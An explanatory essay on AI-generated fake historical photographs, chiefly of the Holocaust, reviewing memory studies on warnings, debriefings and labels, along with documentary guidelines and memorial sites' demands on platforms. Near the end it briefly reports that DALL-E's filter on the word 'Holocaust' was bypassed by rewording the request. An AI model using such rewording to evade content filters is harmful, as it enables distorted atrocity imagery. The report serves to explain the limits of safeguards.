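An editor who has the genuine photograph can print it beside the fake. PetaPixel did this with Helena Waterman-de Jong's portrait, and an archive could do the same with the black-and-white original of the praying schoolchildren. Viewers can then see what the AI changed and have the true version to remember.

The nearest evidence comes from *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence* (Higham, Blank and Luna, 2017), in which participants saw slides of a murder scene and, after each slide, read a short text containing one false detail. When participants noticed that a text contradicted its slide, the false detail improved their memory of the slide. The researchers propose that noticing a change reminds people of the original, which strengthens their memory of both versions and of the difference between them.

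But people who remember the original well can more easily spot a contradiction, so good memory may partly explain both the noticing and the later accuracy. A printed comparison would show the difference to everyone, including people who had never seen the original. It is unclear whether it would help them as much.

Printing the fake again also has a drawback, because repetition tends to make claims seem truer. An editor can limit this effect by making the genuine picture larger and printing "FAKE" across the other one, so that a cropped copy still carries the word. Editors can't make this comparison for an invented person like Hannelore Kaufmann, because no genuine photograph of her exists.

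### A reminder when it matters

People can forget a caption before they are asked about the event, and a reminder at that moment avoids this problem. Higham and colleagues tested reminders in the same experiment. Before the memory test, they told all participants that the texts had contained false details. Half also saw each question in colour, red for details the texts had misstated and green for the rest.

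The general warning left a misinformation effect, but the colour-coded one eliminated it. The colour-coded warning also restored people's ability to judge how far to trust their own answers, which false details usually impair. Higham and colleagues argue that people normally accept the first familiar detail that comes to mind, but that when a question is in red, they know they may have seen two versions, so they search their memory for both and consider where each came from.

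On a test with two options, participants could also use the red colour to reject the detail they remembered reading, without remembering the slide. In the second experiment they had to produce the answers themselves, and the specific warning again eliminated the effect. Participants even remembered some details better when a text had misstated them. Blank and Launay had found no clear advantage for specific warnings, but they had little evidence on the question.

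The method requires knowing which memories are suspect. That is feasible for a teacher starting a lesson on Auschwitz or a search engine answering a question about a well-known fake, but hard in an ordinary conversation. The witnesses had also seen the real event, so they could search their memories for a true version, while most viewers of a fake image of 1943 could only reject the false one.

### Explaining the whole deception

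Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020), in *Fool Me Twice*, examined whether a debriefing still protects people months after reading invented news. In May 2018, a week before Ireland's abortion referendum, participants read four true stories and two invented ones. In one invented story, a campaign had to destroy illegal posters funded by foreign groups.

The debriefing stated that the researchers had made up both stories and that people should ignore them when voting. It then showed the stories again with the word "FALSE" in front. Six months later, 630 of these people and 474 new recruits read four stories, including a version of the poster story and a newly invented one in which Facebook apologised to Irish voters. The table shows how many said they remembered each event.

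| Story | Debriefed six months earlier | New recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal posters (false, shown in May) | 14% | 21% |
| Facebook's apology (false, new) | 9% | 16% |
| The Pope's comments on the referendum (true, new) | 15% | 25% |
| Flowers and messages at a mural in Dublin (true, new) | 79% | 78% |

Debriefed people were a third less likely than new recruits to claim a memory of the poster story. In May, 24% of the debriefed group had claimed one. In the later comparison, 22% of the debriefed group and 30% of new recruits either claimed to remember the story or believed it without remembering it. Seeing the story earlier had not made it more convincing, although research on repeated claims might suggest it would.

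The study had no group that read the poster story in May without a debriefing, so it can't show how many false memories would otherwise have remained. The comparison with new recruits may understate the debriefing's benefit, because people who had read the story and never learned it was false might have done worse than people reading it for the first time.

Part of the benefit seems to be general wariness. The debriefed group was also less likely to remember the Facebook story, which the debriefing had never mentioned, and the Pope's comments, which were real. Only 5% of those who explained how they had spotted the fakes mentioned recognising a story from the earlier survey. A debriefing could therefore make people doubt little-known true events, much as labels on fakes may lead them to dismiss genuine photographs. But the debriefed group was no less likely to remember the flowers at the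 mural, which most people recalled.

Debriefing protected people only narrowly, against the specific falsehood they had seen. Half of the debriefed group saw the same version of the poster story again, and the rest saw one that blamed the opposite campaign. Of those who saw the same version, 13% claimed to remember the event, whether or not the story suited their politics. Of those who saw the other version, 23% claimed to remember it when the story suited their politics and 8% when it did not. By analogy, exposing one AI-generated portrait may do little to protect people against another with a different name and face.

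People who had reported a false memory in May were about twice as likely to report one in November. Murphy and colleagues suggest that some had forgotten or never accepted the debriefing, while others may have had nonbelieved memories, in which people still remember an event they no longer believe happened.

Other studies support debriefing, though over shorter delays. In *Debriefing works*, 1,547 people returned a week after reading fake stories about COVID-19 and receiving a detailed debriefing. Their false memories and false beliefs had declined, and the stories' small effects on their health plans had disappeared. Debriefing was less successful in Greenspan and Loftus (2022), where some people who had been misled about a video still endorsed the false details about a week after being debriefed.

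A social media platform could copy the method by messaging everyone who viewed a fake before it was labeled. But unlike study participants, who have agreed to read what researchers tell them, Facebook users can delete a message unread. The platform would also have to admit that it had shown users the fake, which it has little incentive to do.

### Drawings in place of photographs

Publishers can also avoid making pictures that look like historical records. A drawing's style shows that it is a drawing, even in a screenshot that leaves out the caption. A viewer who remembers the scene will probably also remember that it was drawn. In the model of a caption's path from screen to memory, this would help most with P(link), the chance that someone still connects the disclosure with the picture.

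Guo and colleagues' results suggest that less realistic pictures would also persuade fewer people. Each extra point of perceived realism, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with 0.36 points more belief in a false headline. At that rate, belief would be 1.8 points lower for a picture rated 3 for realism than for one rated 8, a difference nearly as large as the reduction from the correction.

That estimate holds only if realism itself causes belief. Participants rated each picture's realism before they saw its headline, so belief in the headline can't have raised the rating. But the researchers did not vary realism at random, and pictures that looked fake may have shown less plausible events. All the pictures imitated photographs, so the results may not apply to drawings.

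Making images look obviously artificial would probably give only partial protection. Nash's badly doctored photographs still raised estimates of protests and arrests, and written accounts of the balloon ride produced false memories without any picture. People would not mistake a drawing of Hannelore Kaufmann on her tricycle for a snapshot, but it could still persuade them that she was a real person.

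The Archival Producers Alliance's *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* (2024) warns that synthetic material that looks like a primary source may end up in other films and teaching materials, "forever muddying the historical record". Stephanie Jenkins, one of the group's directors, had found that producers were already making false historical footage with little or no disclosure, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance*.

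The guidelines recommend marking AI material visually, for example with a distinctive frame, a different aspect ratio or a change of colour. They advise against relying only on a notice at the start or end of a film, because people often show only excerpts. They also ask producers to keep a record of every AI element, including the prompts, and to put temporary watermarks on synthetic material during editing so that the team doesn't mistake it for archive footage.

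The Alliance also warns about changes that seem harmless. Turning a photograph into a moving image could imply that someone had a film camera at the event, and extending its edges with AI could add people or buildings that were never there. The recommendations draw on the experience of filmmakers, lawyers and AI specialists, not on tests of what audiences remember, and a coloured frame works only if viewers learn what it means.

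### The case for realistic reconstructions

Supporters of AI reconstructions argue that archives preserve only part of the past. The Archival Producers Alliance sees promise in using AI to tell stories that people overlooked, suppressed or never recorded. A museum could show a village that no photographer visited, and a filmmaker could hide the face of a witness in danger. In the film experiment, accurate clips raised students' recall of facts by about half, which is evidence that moving pictures can teach.

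Many educational projects use AI without inventing evidence. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a paper for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, describes Dimensions in Testimony, which lets visitors ask questions of recorded Holocaust survivors. The software chooses each reply from answers the survivor gave. *Tell me, Inge* does the same with the testimony of the survivor Inge Auerbacher and adds 3D animations of scenes for which no film exists. Auerbacher, her relatives and oral historians worked with the developers.

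A 2023 exhibition of AI-generated images in Ashkelon, Israel, drew criticism for modernising and beautifying Holocaust victims. Makhortykh advises teachers not to use virtual reality that simulates life in a concentration camp, and finds limited evidence that virtual and augmented reality improve learning. An educator's essay, *Holocaust education has a growing Gen AI problem* (2026), concludes that the risks of recreating Holocaust scenes with AI outweigh the benefits.

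The two sides disagree mainly about what happens to a picture after the lesson. A teacher can explain that a scene is a reconstruction, point out its guesses and correct a student who misremembers it. Someone who later finds the picture on Facebook gets none of this. The benefit of accurate film clips does not show that realism itself helps, because the researchers did not compare realistic scenes with drawings or animations. Supporters would need to show that students learn something from photographic realism that they can't learn from a drawing, and that this gain is worth the risk of a copy circulating as evidence.

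That risk seems hardest to justify for Auschwitz, where so few wartime photographs exist that convincing invented images could easily outnumber them. The risk is smaller for ancient Rome, since nobody expects photographs of it, though viewers could still pick up false ideas about its armour or buildings.

### Fewer fakes in the first place

The German memorials and archives that signed the January 2026 open letter say AI can serve historical education. But they object to mass-produced scenes, such as invented reunions between prisoners and liberators, which they say lead people to question authentic documents. CBS News quotes a memorial representative named Groschek as saying that such images have "very concrete consequences for how people perceive the Nazi era".

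Besides labels, the Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site and its co-signatories want platforms to look for such content without waiting for complaints, let users report it as misinformation, and exclude the accounts behind it from payment schemes. Cutting off payments would remove the main motive of the creators the BBC traced, but it would not deter people who use fakes to deny or distort the Holocaust.

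Blocking a fake before anyone sees it prevents all of its harm, and no memory experiment is needed to show that. But catching enough fakes is difficult. According to Makhortykh, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E filtered requests containing the word "Holocaust", but a user could get around the filter by describing atrocities against Jews in the 20th century. Open-weight generators may have no filter at all, and a platform that removes pictures on weak evidence could also delete genuine photographs.
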